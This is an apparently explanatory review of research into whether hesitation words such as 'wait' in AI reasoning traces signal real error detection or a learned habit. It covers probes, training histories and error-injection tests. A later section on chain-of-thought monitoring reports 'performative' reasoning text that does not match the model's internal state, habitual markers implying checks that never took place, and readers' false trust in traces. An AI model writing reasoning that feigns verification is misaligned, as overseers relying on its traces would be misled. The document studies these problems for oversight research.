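# Telling Real Error Monitoring from Learned Phrases of Doubt in AI Reasoning Traces

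## What separates tracking an error from repeating a phrase

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working at length, in what researchers call a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it gives an answer. Many models' traces contain phrases such as "wait", "hmm", "actually" or "let me check", which suggest that the model has just spotted a mistake. Sometimes the model has registered a mistake, meaning that something in its computation responded to it. But the same words can also appear because the model is unsure in a general way, or because the text it learned from used them in similar places.

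Researchers who count these words and phrases, called "markers", work from lists. *Steering the Teacher* (2026) sorts them into verification ("let me check"), backtracking ("wait", "actually", "hold on") and hedging ("maybe", "perhaps", "hmm"). This sorting is convenient, but it infers a word's function from its form. Backtracking means revising or redoing an earlier step, and a model can do that without writing "wait", or write "wait" and then carry on as before. Some engineers already act on the words alone. *TrigReason* (2026) pairs a small reasoning model with a large one and treats a match on a list of hesitation phrases as a sign that the small model is stuck. The list comes from 960 traces and includes only phrases that, on manual review, consistently conveyed hesitation in context.

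### How a trace comes about

A language model produces a reasoning trace one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step, the model uses all the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next token, and a sampling program draws one and adds it to the text. Neither the model nor the program edits earlier tokens, so a wrong number stays in the trace and is part of the input for every later token.

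The written text is also part of the model's computation. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that within a single step, information moves through the network's layers in only one direction. A result from the last layers can return to the first layers only as a token that the model writes and then reads. Any sufficiently long chain of serial reasoning therefore has to pass through the trace, which acts as working memory. A "wait" enters that memory like any other token and changes the probabilities of the tokens that follow.

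Two kinds of training shape what models write in their reasoning traces. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the network to make high-scoring attempts more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes training a model called R1-Zero this way. A mathematics answer earned 1 if it matched the reference answer and 0 if it did not, with a further reward for setting out the working and the answer in the required format. In fine-tuning on traces, developers train the model to predict finished traces, often from another model, token by token. Neither method scores whether a "wait" was justified. Reinforcement learning makes the word more likely if attempts that contain it tend to end in right answers, and fine-tuning makes it more likely wherever the source text had it.

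While solving an equation with nested square roots, an intermediate version of R1-Zero wrote the much-quoted line "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." DeepSeek's researchers took this, along with a sudden rise in the use of "wait" during training, as a sign that the model was learning to rethink. The algebra printed before the interruption is correct, but an ellipsis hides the text immediately before it. After the interruption, the model returns to the original equation and squares both sides, as it had at the start. The omitted text may contain an error, so the printed example doesn't show whether the model was responding to one.

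Looking inside the network offers another kind of evidence. Activations are the numbers that a network computes at each layer for each token. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property, such as whether the answer will turn out wrong, from those numbers. In its simplest form it computes

p(error) = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the list of activations, w and b are learned weights, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The usual score for a probe is AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so that 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, give a sense of the scale: in a small model without special reasoning training, a probe on the first step of working predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.787, while a classifier that saw only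 the words of that step reached 0.590.

A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. Steering is one way to test whether it does. The experimenter adds a chosen direction v to the activations, h′ = h + αv, where α sets the strength, and checks whether the model's behaviour changes.

### One slip and two models

A hall has 17 rows of 24 seats, and eight ushers divide the seats equally. How many seats does each usher look after? Below are two versions of the start of a trace for this problem, identical until the addition.

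| Without the slip | With the slip |
|---|---|
| 17 × 20 = 340 | 17 × 20 = 340 |
| 17 × 4 = 68 | 17 × 4 = 68 |
| 340 + 68 = 408, so 17 × 24 = 408 | 340 + 68 = 398, so 17 × 24 = 398 |

An experimenter gives each version to a model and lets the model continue. Model A might write "Wait, let me check that" after 398 but go straight on to the division after 408, while model B might write the same sentence after both numbers.

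Someone who has only the right-hand trace cannot tell the models apart, because both make a slip and then write a marker. A successful repair does not show which model wrote the trace either. After writing "let me check that", Model B may well add 340 and 68 again, get 408 and correct itself, but it would have done the same addition after a correct result. The models behave differently on the left-hand trace, which this reader has not seen.

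One pair of continuations is still not enough, because sampling is random. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a reasoning model defines a distribution over many possible traces, and that a single sample is inadequate evidence about what caused what. Each version therefore has to be run many times. In an invented example, model A writes a marker in 70 of 100 continuations after the slip and in 5 of 100 without it, while model B writes one in 70 of 100 either way. The share after errors is the hit rate, and the share after correct steps is the false-alarm rate. Together they give sensitivity, which is how well markers separate errors from correct steps, and the criterion, which is how readily markers appear at all. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of paired test on real models, with arithmetic errors written into otherwise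 correct working. The models fell between A and B, since markers were more common after errors but also followed correct steps.

The pair cannot distinguish B from a model C that writes "wait" whenever a calculation is hard for it, whether or not there is an error. Both would behave the same way on the seating problem. To separate them, the experimenter needs an easier sum with the same layout, where B should still write "wait" and C should not. Model A may also be reacting to something other than the error. The number 398 is an improbable continuation of "340 + 68 =", and an improbable token could affect the model's later predictions even if it has no process for detecting errors. A control for this is a step that is correct but unexpected, such as switching without notice to 20 × 24 − 3 × 24 = 480 − 72 = 408. If A writes "wait" there too, part of its apparent ability to catch errors is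 a reaction to unexpected text.

### Three causes and what each predicts

The three imagined models stand for three possible causes of a marker: a detected error, general uncertainty and habit. Models detect errors through error monitoring, a process whose output depends on whether an error has occurred and which can change what the model does next. This definition is functional, so a phone's autocorrect program satisfies it, and it doesn't imply that a model feels doubt or experiences anything. A marker that comes from habit is a learned phrase of doubt, which the model writes because similar text had one at that point, whether or not anything is wrong.

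| | Detected error | General uncertainty | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Soon after the slip, or after its first odd consequence | Spread over the hard stretches, before slips as well as after | At familiar places, such as after a result or just before the answer |
| False alarms | Few | Many on hard steps that are correct, few on easy ones | About as many after correct steps as after wrong ones in the same layout |
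| Later revision | The model returns to the faulty step and changes it | Mixed: rechecks, changes of method, sometimes a right answer dropped for a wrong one | Mostly a restatement that confirms what was there |
| Internal state | Activations differ between the two versions before the marker, and altering that difference alters the marker | Low confidence in any answer over much of the trace | No relevant difference between the two versions |

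The timing row needs some care because a model might detect an error late. In the seating problem, the faulty addition leads to 398 divided by 8, which is 49.75, but each person must look after a whole number of seats. A model might miss the faulty addition and write "wait" only when it reaches the fraction. That would still be real detection, but Kou and colleagues counted markers within two sentences of the injected error, so their count could miss it.

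There is plenty of evidence that markers of doubt accompany wrong answers, but it is hard to interpret. Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Oops, Wait*, measured the probability that a 32-billion-parameter model assigned to starting a new paragraph with "Wait". It averaged 25.75% in traces that ended in a wrong answer and 15.40% in traces that ended in a right one. Length does not seem to fully explain such patterns. *Know When to Stop* (2026) compares traces of similar length from a smaller model and finds more recalculation and self-contradiction in the wrong ones. But either of two causes could produce the correlation: wrong traces contain more errors to detect, and they tend to come from harder problems, on which a model is less certain throughout.

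*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for general uncertainty. The study trained probes to predict the model's final multiple-choice answer at each point in a trace, and used a second model to label steps that looked like backtracking, sudden realisation or reconsideration. On a set of general-knowledge questions, these steps made up about 2.0% of all steps in responses where the probe stayed at least 90% confident throughout, and 4.5% in the other responses. Within a response, however, they did not reliably occur near shifts in the probe's prediction. General uncertainty would produce roughly this pattern, with more signs of doubt in less confident responses but no fixed place for them within a response. At least some of the labelled steps in the consistently confident responses may well come from habit, or from routine checks of an answer already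 settled.

The habit of sounding reflective has a documented source in at least one well-known model, DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero. To prepare it, human annotators converted traces into a natural, conversational style, and a language model then rewrote further examples to match. The developers preferred first-person reasoning that included reflection and verification, largely because users found it more engaging. They state that the vivid reasoning patterns "primarily reflect DeepSeek-engineered heuristics". This shows where a reflective tone can come from, but not what prompts any particular "wait".

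A model can write "wait" for several reasons at once. If the people or models behind the training text tended to write "wait" after noticing mistakes, then detecting mistakes helps a model predict the word, and learning to imitate it could also give the model a working error signal. Habit might explain the choice of word, uncertainty might make it more frequent overall, and a detected mistake might make it likely enough to appear at a particular point. Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, found features in one model's activations that raise the probability of "wait" and others that lower it. Amplifying some of these features led the model to restart from the beginning, express uncertainty or wrap up. These results don't suggest that a single error feature controls the word.

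A marker can be useful even when no sign of an error triggered it. Model B writes "let me check that" out of habit, but once the phrase is in working memory, the most likely continuation is a check. If the second addition comes out as 408, the habit has led the model to correct an error that no process had detected.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, tested something close to this. They let a model finish its answer, then ran it again with an added cue that began "Wait, we need to reconsider". The experimenters had chosen the words, so the cue reflected no detection by the model. Accuracy on a set of competition-style mathematics problems nevertheless rose by 8.41 percentage points under high entropy, meaning that the model had spread its probability over many possible next tokens. Changes of course that the model made unprompted were rare,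 at about 6% of traces, and generally did not improve accuracy. The cue came with a second attempt at the problem, so some of the gain may belong to the attempt and not to the wording. Still, a better answer after "wait" is weak evidence that the model had found anything wrong.

### When marker and detection come apart

Internal detection and a marker can each be present or absent. The four combinations are shown here for the trace that contains the slip.

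| | Marker | No marker |
|---|---|---|
| **Error detected internally** | "398. Wait, 340 + 68 is 408." | The trace keeps 398, but the final answer is 51, which follows from 408 |
| **Error not detected** | "398. Wait, let me check. 340 + 68 = 398. Yes." | "398. Divided by 8, that is about 50 seats each." |

A reader can see which column a trace belongs to but has to infer the row. The lower left cell misleads most easily because the text contains a doubt, a check and a reassurance, yet the error remains uncorrected.

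Boppana and colleagues offer a suggestive real case of detection with a marker. On a question about Python 3, the probe increasingly favoured an answer that would be right for Python 2. At step 38 the model began writing about the difference between the versions, and the probe's reading moved to another answer at around the same time, so the written change of mind accompanied an internal one. In their counterexample, a history question, the probe was over 90% confident from the outset, while the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times. They call such text performative. In the web summary, Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater*, the researchers add that they mean only to describe a mismatch between text and internal state, not to ascribe deception to the model.

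Error detection is harder to establish when the trace contains no marker of doubt, since the marker would have been the visible sign. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) planted the error 3 + 4 = 6 in a model's trace. The error carried through uncorrected to a conclusion of $20, but the model then gave the right final answer, $18. The researchers infer that the model detected the error silently. It might also have ignored its trace and solved the problem afresh, and they went on to test this alternative. The probe of Yuan and colleagues predicted failure from the first step, where fewer than 1 in 100 traces contained hedging language, so there was plainly an internal signal with hardly any markers. But Yuan and colleagues stress that the signal precedes any error in the text. It is therefore better described as predicting failure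 than as detecting an error.

A trace can also reach the right answer despite an error, either by luck or because the question doesn't depend on the faulty step. If someone had asked only whether the hall has more than 390 seats, both 398 and 408 would have led to the right answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examines 24 traces that reached a correct answer despite a reasoning error. In seven of them, the error was numerical or algebraic and the requested conclusion did not depend on it, so those correct answers can be explained without assuming hidden error detection.

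This difference matters for chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of reading a model's traces to oversee it. Korbak and colleagues recommend such monitoring as one of several layers of safety, but warn that traces are incomplete and that monitoring them can create a false sense of security. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) lists three ways monitoring can fail: the trace omits the information, the trace is illegible, or the monitor misjudges what is plainly there. When a model doesn't flag an error, the overseer may miss a warning, and a habitual "wait" can lead the overseer to believe the model made a check that never took place. It is not clear that people are good at this kind of reading. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants who saw a reasoning trace accepted 64.5% of the model's answers, and 41.9% of the answers they accepted were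 wrong. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) finds that readers' trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with the model's answer, even when the reasoning was flawed. DeepSeek's developers acknowledge that the first-person style they gave R1 may lead to unwarranted trust.

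## Where the hesitation words come from in training

R1's conversational style came partly from edited examples, but R1-Zero had no worked examples to imitate. Its developers used zero-RL, which applies reinforcement learning directly to a base model, a model trained only to predict text. If "wait" had first appeared during reinforcement learning, the obvious explanation would be that it helped the model solve problems, but if the base model already wrote it, there are other explanations, including imitation of web text.

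### What DeepSeek counted

The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., *Nature*, September 2025) contains the word counts behind the "aha moment". Three experts suggested words that signal reflection and combined them into a list of ten: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". The number of these words rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" followed a different course. It was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. The researchers concluded that the model learns different forms of reflection at specific stages.

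These are raw counts, and R1-Zero's responses became much longer during training. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, compared the finished R1-Zero with its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on 500 competition-style problems from the MATH collection. Correct responses grew from an average of 621 characters to 4,965, and incorrect ones from 1,039 to 8,206. If the model used "but" and "check" at the same rate throughout, responses eight times as long would contain about eight times as many of them. The two teams may not have used the same problems, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but length alone could plausibly account for the whole five- to sevenfold rise. Length explains the late jump in "wait" much less well, since that word started from almost nothing.

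The growth in length may itself be partly a side effect of the training algorithm. In GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used, the model writes a group of attempts at each problem, and each attempt receives a score called an advantage:

A = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group.

Suppose two of eight attempts are right. The right ones then have an advantage of about +1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58, and every token in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage. Liu and colleagues point out that GRPO also divides by the attempt's length, so the penalty per token is about 0.0012 in a wrong attempt of 500 tokens but only about 0.00012 in one of 5,000. This favours long wrong answers over short wrong ones, whether or not the extra text contains any useful checking.

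### Reflection before reinforcement learning

DeepSeek-V3-Base learned from plenty of text that could have taught it to sound reflective. Its developers trained it on web pages and e-books, and they acknowledge in the *Nature* supplement that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. They also say the base model's training included "a significant volume of reasoning trace data".

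Liu and colleagues ran this base model on the 500 MATH problems and found a fair amount of self-reflection before any reinforcement learning. In a question about Pascal's triangle, it wrote "*awkward silence* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." The stage direction looks more like web forum writing than a mathematical habit. Another response contained "Aha!" when the model had thought of an identity to use and there was no apparent mistake. To count reflection more carefully, the researchers required both a keyword match and a second model's agreement. They left "wait" off their keyword list because it often gave false positives. Their experiment therefore shows that the base model could write "wait" and could reflect, but it doesn't give a rate for the word to compare with DeepSeek's curve.

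The ability to recover from errors also begins before reinforcement learning. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025) tested 40 checkpoints, or saved intermediate versions, of the OLMo-2 models on six datasets. Each checkpoint was given reasoning that led to a wrong answer, followed by "Wait," and continued from there. Of the 240 combinations of checkpoint and dataset, 231 showed recovery from at least one error from another source, and 154 showed recovery from at least one of the model's own. One success is a lenient criterion, but accuracy also rose with more pre-training, and its correlation with the logarithm of the computing power used averaged 0.76.

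Two features of the study's design limit what can be concluded from this result. The study counted every correct answer as reflection, even if the answer didn't acknowledge the error, so a model that ignored the faulty reasoning and solved the problem from scratch would have passed. The experimenters also wrote "Wait," themselves. When Kou and colleagues later let the finished 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 base model write freely, it used the word only 0.16 times per 1,000 tokens. The OLMo-2 results are therefore evidence that these models can recover when given that prompt, though they seldom produce it themselves.

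### Following the word through open models

Kou and colleagues studied where the word "wait" comes from, but not the ability to monitor errors. They collected solutions to 500 MATH problems from 120 models, searched the text for every spelling of "wait", and calculated its rate per 1,000 tokens. They considered the word nearly absent if the rate was below 0.05, or one "wait" in 20,000 tokens. Where possible, they compared a model before and after a given stage of training. Some of their results are below.

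| Starting model | Further training | Accuracy | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Reinforcement learning (Open-Reasoner-Zero) | 10.8% → 91.4% | 0 → under 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Fine-tuning on R1's traces | 35.8% → 89.5% | under 0.01 → 3.25 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Reinforcement learning (General-Reasoner) | 71.2% → 79.0% | under 0.01 → 0.29 |
| OLMo-3 7B, after pre-training | Mid-training | 0.1% → 35.7% | 0.04 → 4.03 |
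| OLMo-3 7B, finished base | Reinforcement learning (RL-Zero) | 52.3% → 84.9% | 5.07 → 12.68 |
| MiMo-7B base | Reinforcement learning (RL-Zero) | 65.8% → 76.4% | 4.95 → 6.62 |

The first two rows make the most striking comparison because both models started from the same base, though its starting accuracy differs between the rows because the prompts differed. The two models end up about equally accurate, but the one fine-tuned on R1's traces writes "wait" nearly two thousand times as often as the reinforcement-learning model, which wrote it four times in about 2.4 million tokens.

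Kou and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger set of 18 zero-RL runs that started from base models that didn't use "wait". Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, yet "wait" stayed below 0.05 per 1,000 tokens in 17 of the 18. This count excludes released models whose published accuracy the researchers couldn't approximately reproduce; with those included, it is 22 of 23. No other hesitation word clearly replaced "wait". In the team's own three runs on Qwen2.5-Math models, "however" made up almost all the sentence openers they grouped with "wait", while "hmm", "hold on" and "let me check" hardly appeared.

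Fine-tuning on reasoning traces usually led models to write "wait". Of 14 models whose base versions lacked the word, 13 wrote it at least 0.5 times per 1,000 tokens after fine-tuning. The fourteenth, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, mostly opened its sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead. This exception fits the idea that models copy the phrasing of the traces they learn from, whether or not it includes "wait".

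OLMo-3's developers released versions from several stages of training, so we can see when the model began to use "wait" often. The word occurred at most 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens during pre-training and 4.03 times after mid-training, a later stage with a different mix of data that included reasoning traces. Accuracy rose from 0.1% to 35.7% during the same stage, and the checkpoints can't separate the increased use of "wait" from this gain in ability or identify the documents responsible. A panel of experts examined 27 occurrences of "wait" from after mid-training and judged only 15 to be reflective.

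The exception among the zero-RL runs was General-Reasoner's, which started from Qwen3-4B-Base. The base model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens. After reinforcement learning, the rate was 0.29 per 1,000 tokens, roughly a tenth of what is typical after fine-tuning on traces, and most uses opened a self-correction, such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here." The word still appeared when the researchers changed the sampling settings, so it was probably not an accident of one evaluation. Kou and colleagues suspect that the word was latent in the base model, whose pre-training included a stage rich in reasoning and synthetic data, which is plausible but untested. The same recipe reached only 0.04 with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base. When Kou's team ran its own reinforcement learning on the 4-billion-parameter base, the rate rose briefly to 0.08 and ended at 0.03. Reinforcement learning can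 evidently make a nearly absent word noticeable, though it rarely did so in these runs.

### When reinforcement learning multiplies the word

Where the base model already wrote "wait", reinforcement learning sometimes made it much more common. In the OLMo-3 RL-Zero run, the rate rose from about 5 per 1,000 tokens to a peak of 17.0 at step 1,900, then fell to about 12.7 in the released model. MiMo's increase was smaller. The effect also depends on the training recipe. Kou and colleagues trained the same OLMo-3 base with their own version of GRPO, which had no penalty for drifting away from the starting model. After 400 steps, the rate of "wait" had fallen to 0.81 times its initial value, whereas it had risen to 1.58 times at the same step of the released run.

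Some of the changes in the OLMo-3 run look more like a habit spreading than like better error detection. On one problem, the base model wrote "Wait, is that correct?" and the final model used "wait" 36 times in a single solution, including "Wait, 2 is 2/1." Repeated forms such as "Wait, wait" nearly doubled as a share of all uses of the word. The rate of "wait" also rose more on easy problems, from 4.62 to 17.10 per 1,000 tokens on grade-school word problems, compared with 5.03 to 7.37 on a difficult high-school competition. If the word simply reflected difficulty, the rate should be higher on the competition. However, the comparison covers only responses that the model finished, which may exclude many of the competition problems on which it struggled most. Short solutions might also devote a larger share of their text to checking.

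The sharp rise in "wait" in DeepSeek's original curve is compatible with reinforcement learning making a rare word more frequent after the model had already learned it. Liu and colleagues' examples show that DeepSeek-V3-Base had learned the word, but no one has shown that this is what happened in R1-Zero. With 671 billion parameters, DeepSeek-V3-Base is also far larger than any model in the zero-RL runs that Kou and colleagues studied, which had at most 32 billion and were evaluated mainly on mathematics in English.

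*Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a trillion-parameter model spontaneously developed self-verification and a humanlike tone under zero-RL. Larger models might well behave differently, but Kou and colleagues note that this work doesn't give the base model's rate of "wait". The training also combined reinforcement learning with fine-tuning. After a first round, the researchers selected the model's shortest correct traces, cut passages that the model itself judged redundant, and fine-tuned the original base model on the result before continuing. No human wrote those traces, but fine-tuning on them could lock in whatever phrasing had emerged in the first round.

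### Planting the word and training it away

Comparisons of existing models are unavoidably confounded because the models differ in their data and training recipes as well as in their use of "wait". To address this, Kou and colleagues took Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small base model that almost never writes "wait", and fine-tuned it on 512 correct traces in which sentences opened with "Wait,". The model then used the word 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. The researchers had predicted that reinforcement learning would make the word more frequent, but after 400 steps it did not occur once in about 3.1 million tokens. Accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%.

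"Wait" may have disappeared only because reinforcement learning shortened the responses by cutting padding. Training imposed a limit of 3,072 tokens, and 48.4% of the fine-tuned model's responses hit it and earned no reward. This gave the model a strong incentive to be brief, whatever words it used, and its average response shrank from 2,466 tokens to 767. But a second version, seeded with only 64 traces, hit the limit in just 18.5% of responses and also lost the word almost completely.

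The researchers then repeated the main experiment with a limit of 8,192 tokens and looked only at finished responses. The rate still fell from 7.45 to below 0.01 per 1,000 tokens, while accuracy rose from 43.9% to 68.2%. They conclude that length was not the cause. The control makes a pure length effect much less likely, but at the start of training 23.3% of responses still reached the new limit, so training still favoured responses that ended in time. If "wait" tended to send this small model into long loops, reinforcement learning could have suppressed the word for that reason even with the longer limit.

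To test whether any planted opener would disappear, another version used the same traces with "Next," in place of "Wait,". Reinforcement learning reduced "Next," to about 12% of its earlier rate, so much of the loss seems to affect planted openers in general, although "wait" declined considerably more. With the longer token limit, the "Next," model never wrote "wait" in its final sample but reached 66.6% accuracy, close to the 68.2% of the model seeded with "Wait,", so learning the word first gave no clear advantage.

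The planted "Wait," was also unusual because it only opened sentences in short, correct traces. A model fine-tuned on those traces would have had little opportunity to connect the word with finding a mistake. Reinforcement learning removed this "Wait," but that doesn't show it would also remove one that reliably led to useful corrections. Testing that would require fine-tuning a model on traces in which the word accompanies real errors and their corrections, then checking whether the word survives reinforcement learning.

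### From origin to function

A model can learn a word from training data and still use it meaningfully. Models learn "therefore" this way, and can still use it where a conclusion follows. In the seating problem, model A writes "wait" after slips and model B writes it whether or not it has slipped, but both could have learned the word from the same traces. The training histories do, however, undermine the inference that a model writing "wait" more often has newly acquired the ability to reflect.

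In OLMo-3 RL-Zero, hesitation markers inherited from the base model distinguished injected errors better after reinforcement learning, though they also became somewhat more common after correct steps. Kou and colleagues had predicted the increase after correct steps but no improvement in picking out errors. They argued that if "wait" often leads to a recheck and the recheck sometimes rescues an answer, training rewards the sequence "wait, then recheck" wherever it occurs in successful traces, with or without an error before it. One possible explanation for the improvement is that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms that its base already has, as some comparisons of models' internals suggest.

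Self-correction doesn't depend on the word "wait" either. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes the "aha moment" as the point when a model becomes able to reconsider earlier text, often with phrases such as "wait" or "alternatively". But *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) cites a smaller replication of R1-style training in which the model developed complex self-correction without the "Wait, wait" phrasing. The 17 zero-RL runs are weaker evidence on this point than they may seem. Their large gains in accuracy without "wait" could come from models correcting themselves in other words or making fewer mistakes in the first place, and counting a word can't distinguish the two.

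It is also unclear how much visible reflection contributes to a trained model's accuracy. Liu and colleagues selected questions on which R1-Zero had reflected in at least one of eight attempts. They sampled 100 responses to each question and compared those with and without reflection. For nearly half of the questions, the reflective responses were no more accurate. Comparing responses to the same question removes most of the influence of difficulty. However, a model may still reflect more on attempts that have already gone badly, which would make reflection look less useful than it is. Reflection might also have helped during training by leading the model to try more approaches, and comparing the trained model's responses would miss that benefit.

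## Injecting errors and counting hits and false alarms

Counting how often a model writes "wait" cannot show whether the word follows mistakes, because nobody knows in advance where an ordinary trace contains them. Experimenters can solve this problem by inserting a mistake at a known place in the trace. Kou and colleagues ran this kind of test on OLMo-3 at successive points in its reinforcement learning.

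### The paired test

For each problem, the researchers take a correct but unfinished solution, called a prefix, and make a copy with one arithmetic error added. The two seating-problem traces, one ending in 408 and the other in 398, would be such a pair. The model continues each version for at most 300 tokens, and a program searches the first two sentences of each continuation for a marker. A marker counts as a hit if it follows the faulty prefix and as a false alarm if it follows the correct one.

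The program counts any word or phrase on a fixed list. Besides "wait", "hmm", "hold on" and "actually", the list includes "but", "however", "alternatively", "oh", "no" and phrases such as "let me check" and "I made a mistake". Kou's team registered this broad count as the main outcome before the study and also reports a count for "wait" alone.

The program only matches words, so it avoids relying on a language model to judge whether a passage counts as a revision, which can mislead. In a blind audit of 60 sentences, one model judge found that the share of sentences making a revision fell from 26.0% in the base model to 12.9% late in reinforcement learning. Human experts who labelled the same sentences found that it rose from 1.3% to 15.9%.

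### Sensitivity and criterion

A hit rate means little on its own. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which deals with tests of how well people check AI output, points out that scoring only hits rewards suspicion, because a person who objects to every sentence will catch every error. Signal detection theory therefore uses both the hit rate and the false alarm rate to calculate sensitivity and the criterion.

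The theory assumes that every case yields some amount of evidence for a signal, here evidence that a step is wrong. The amount varies, forming one bell curve for correct steps and another, further to the right, for errors. The observer responds whenever the evidence passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. A positive c is conservative and a negative one liberal. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) uses the same two numbers to describe when language models choose to act. The formulas are

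d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z takes a proportion and gives the point on a standard bell curve with that proportion of the area to its left. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. For the seating problem, model A's invented rates of 70% for hits and 5% for false alarms give a d′ of 2.17 and a c of 0.56. Model B's rates, 70% for both, give a d′ of 0 and a c of −0.52.

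Rates of exactly 0 or 1 would make z infinite. Kou and colleagues avoid this with a standard correction that adds one half to the number of hits and one to the number of trials, so that 20 hits out of 20 become 20.5 out of 21, or 0.976. They correct false alarms the same way.

The formulas also assume that both bell curves are equally wide, which a single pair of rates cannot test. If the curve for errors is wider because some planted errors are obvious and others subtle, d′ can change even when only the threshold has moved. An experimenter could check the assumption by making the model more or less ready to write markers, for instance through the prompt, and seeing whether d′ stays the same.

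### OLMo-3 before and after reinforcement learning

For "wait" alone, the base model had a hit rate of 47.1% and a false-alarm rate of 19.9%. The corresponding z values are −0.07 and −0.85. Their difference, taken before rounding, gives a d′ of about 0.77, and half their sum with the sign reversed gives a c of 0.46. After the RL-Zero run, the rates were 73.7% and 25.4%, with z values of 0.63 and −0.66, so d′ rose to 1.29 and c fell to 0.01.

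The table also gives the figures for any marker on the list, including those for two OLMo Think models. Their developers fine-tuned them on reasoning traces and preferences before reinforcement learning. Rates marked "about" are calculated from d′ and c.

| Model | Marker | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B base | "wait" | 47.1% | 19.9% | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| After RL-Zero | "wait" | 73.7% | 25.4% | 1.29 | 0.01 |
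| OLMo-3 7B base | any | about 57% | 34.7% | 0.57 | 0.11 |
| After RL-Zero | any | about 78% | 37.8% | 1.09 | −0.24 |
| OLMo-3 7B Think, before RL | any | about 71% | about 39% | 0.82 | −0.14 |
| After RL | any | about 76% | about 37% | 1.02 | −0.19 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B Think, before RL | any | about 75% | about 39% | 0.97 | −0.20 |
| After RL | any | about 68% | about 35% | 0.86 | −0.05 |

These figures rule out the possibility that OLMo-3 writes "wait" purely out of habit. Even the base model wrote it more than twice as often after a planted error as after the correct step in the same place. But the error may not have caused every "wait" that followed it. The base model would presumably have written "wait" after about 20 of every 100 faulty prefixes even if the error had made no difference, so only about 27 of its 47 hits per 100 are attributable to the error. After RL-Zero, about 48 of 74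 are.

Kou and colleagues describe the marker after RL-Zero as a more sensitive but more liberal alarm. Most of the fall in c comes from the extra hits, so "more liberal" need not mean that the model became careless. For "wait" alone, z(hit rate) rose by 0.71 and z(false-alarm rate) by only 0.18, and c weights the two equally. In ordinary traces, the word became about two and a half times as frequent over the same training, a much steeper rise than in false alarms. Some of the extra occurrences probably follow real errors, and others belong to chains such as "Wait, wait", which the test counts once.

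As a group, the other words on the longer list added almost no information about the planted errors beyond what "wait" provided. In the base model, when "wait" was absent, another marker appeared between 18% and 19% of the time after errors and equally often after correct steps. After RL-Zero, the shares were about 18% and 17%. This is why d′ is lower when any marker counts than when only "wait" does. "But" and "however" are probably responsible, since they also introduce ordinary contrasts. "Hold on" might do better by itself, but Kou and colleagues do not report it separately.

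Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning changed much less. Sensitivity rose slightly in the 7-billion-parameter Think model and fell slightly in the 32-billion-parameter one. The researchers had predicted that the larger model's criterion would become more liberal, but it became more conservative. Both models were already liberal before reinforcement learning. The marked gain in sensitivity therefore comes from the RL-Zero series, a single training run. Its 95% interval for "wait" alone, from 1.16 to 1.44, accounts for randomness in the evaluation but not for variation between training runs.

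### What one marker is worth as evidence

A reader who sees a "wait" wants to know how likely it is that the preceding step is wrong. The hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate gives the likelihood ratio, which says how many times as common the marker is after errors as after correct steps. For "wait" it rose from 47.1/19.9, about 2.4, to 73.7/25.4, about 2.9. By Bayes' rule,

odds of an error after seeing the marker = odds before × likelihood ratio.

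The answer therefore depends on how common errors are. The next table imagines 1,000 steps of which 5% are wrong.

| | Base | After RL-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| "Wait" after the 50 wrong steps | about 24 | about 37 |
| "Wait" after the 950 correct steps | about 189 | about 241 |
| Chance of an error, given "wait" | 11% | 13% |
| Chance of an error, given no "wait" | 3.4% | 1.8% |

If half the steps were wrong, "wait" would follow an error about 70% of the time before RL-Zero and 74% after. Both error rates are hypothetical, and the calculation assumes that a model's own errors prompt the word as often as planted ones do.

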